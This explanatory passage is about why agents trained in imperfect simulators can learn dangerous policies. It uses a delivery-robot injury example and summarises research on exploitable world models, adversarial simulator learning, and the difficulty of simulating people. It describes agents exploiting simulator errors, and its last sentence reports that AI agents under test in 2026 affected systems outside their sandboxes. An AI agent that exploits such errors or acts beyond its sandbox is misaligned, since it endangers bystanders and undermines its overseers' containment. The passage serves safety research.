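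An error of two percentage points in a simulator's injury rate could make the earlier delivery robot learn the dangerous route. The robot earned 10 for crossing the square, with a 3% injury rate, and 9 for going around. If the designers count an injury as a loss of 50, crossing is worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so the robot should go around. But if simulated pedestrians step aside a little more readily than real ones and the simulated injury rate is 1%, crossing appears to be worth 9.5, and the robot learns to cross.

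*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that if an agent may choose among all policies, including ones that change over time, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or scores them all equally. Much the same holds for many smaller sets of policies, and even limiting the agent to a finite list of policies does not prevent exploitability in general.

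The theorem shows only that a wrong ranking exists, not that training will lead to it or that the mistake will hurt anyone. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a relaxed version of the problem. A shorter horizon helps because prediction errors build up. If a model has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is about 37%.

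Researchers can also train an agent on several models at once, so that it can't depend on the mistakes of just one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* treats simulator learning as a game in which one player improves the simulator while another looks for the policy whose simulated value is furthest from its real value. This directs effort to the errors that matter most. But measuring the real value of a dangerous policy requires running it or having relevant data, so the method still needs real-world evidence.

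People are especially hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues note that a simulator would have to predict how people change their behavior in response to the agent, and that safety matters most in tasks involving people. This difficulty also limits the accelerated tests of automated cars. Practicing in a simulator also protects people only if the agent can't affect anything outside it, which can't be taken for granted because AI agents under test in 2026 affected outside systems.
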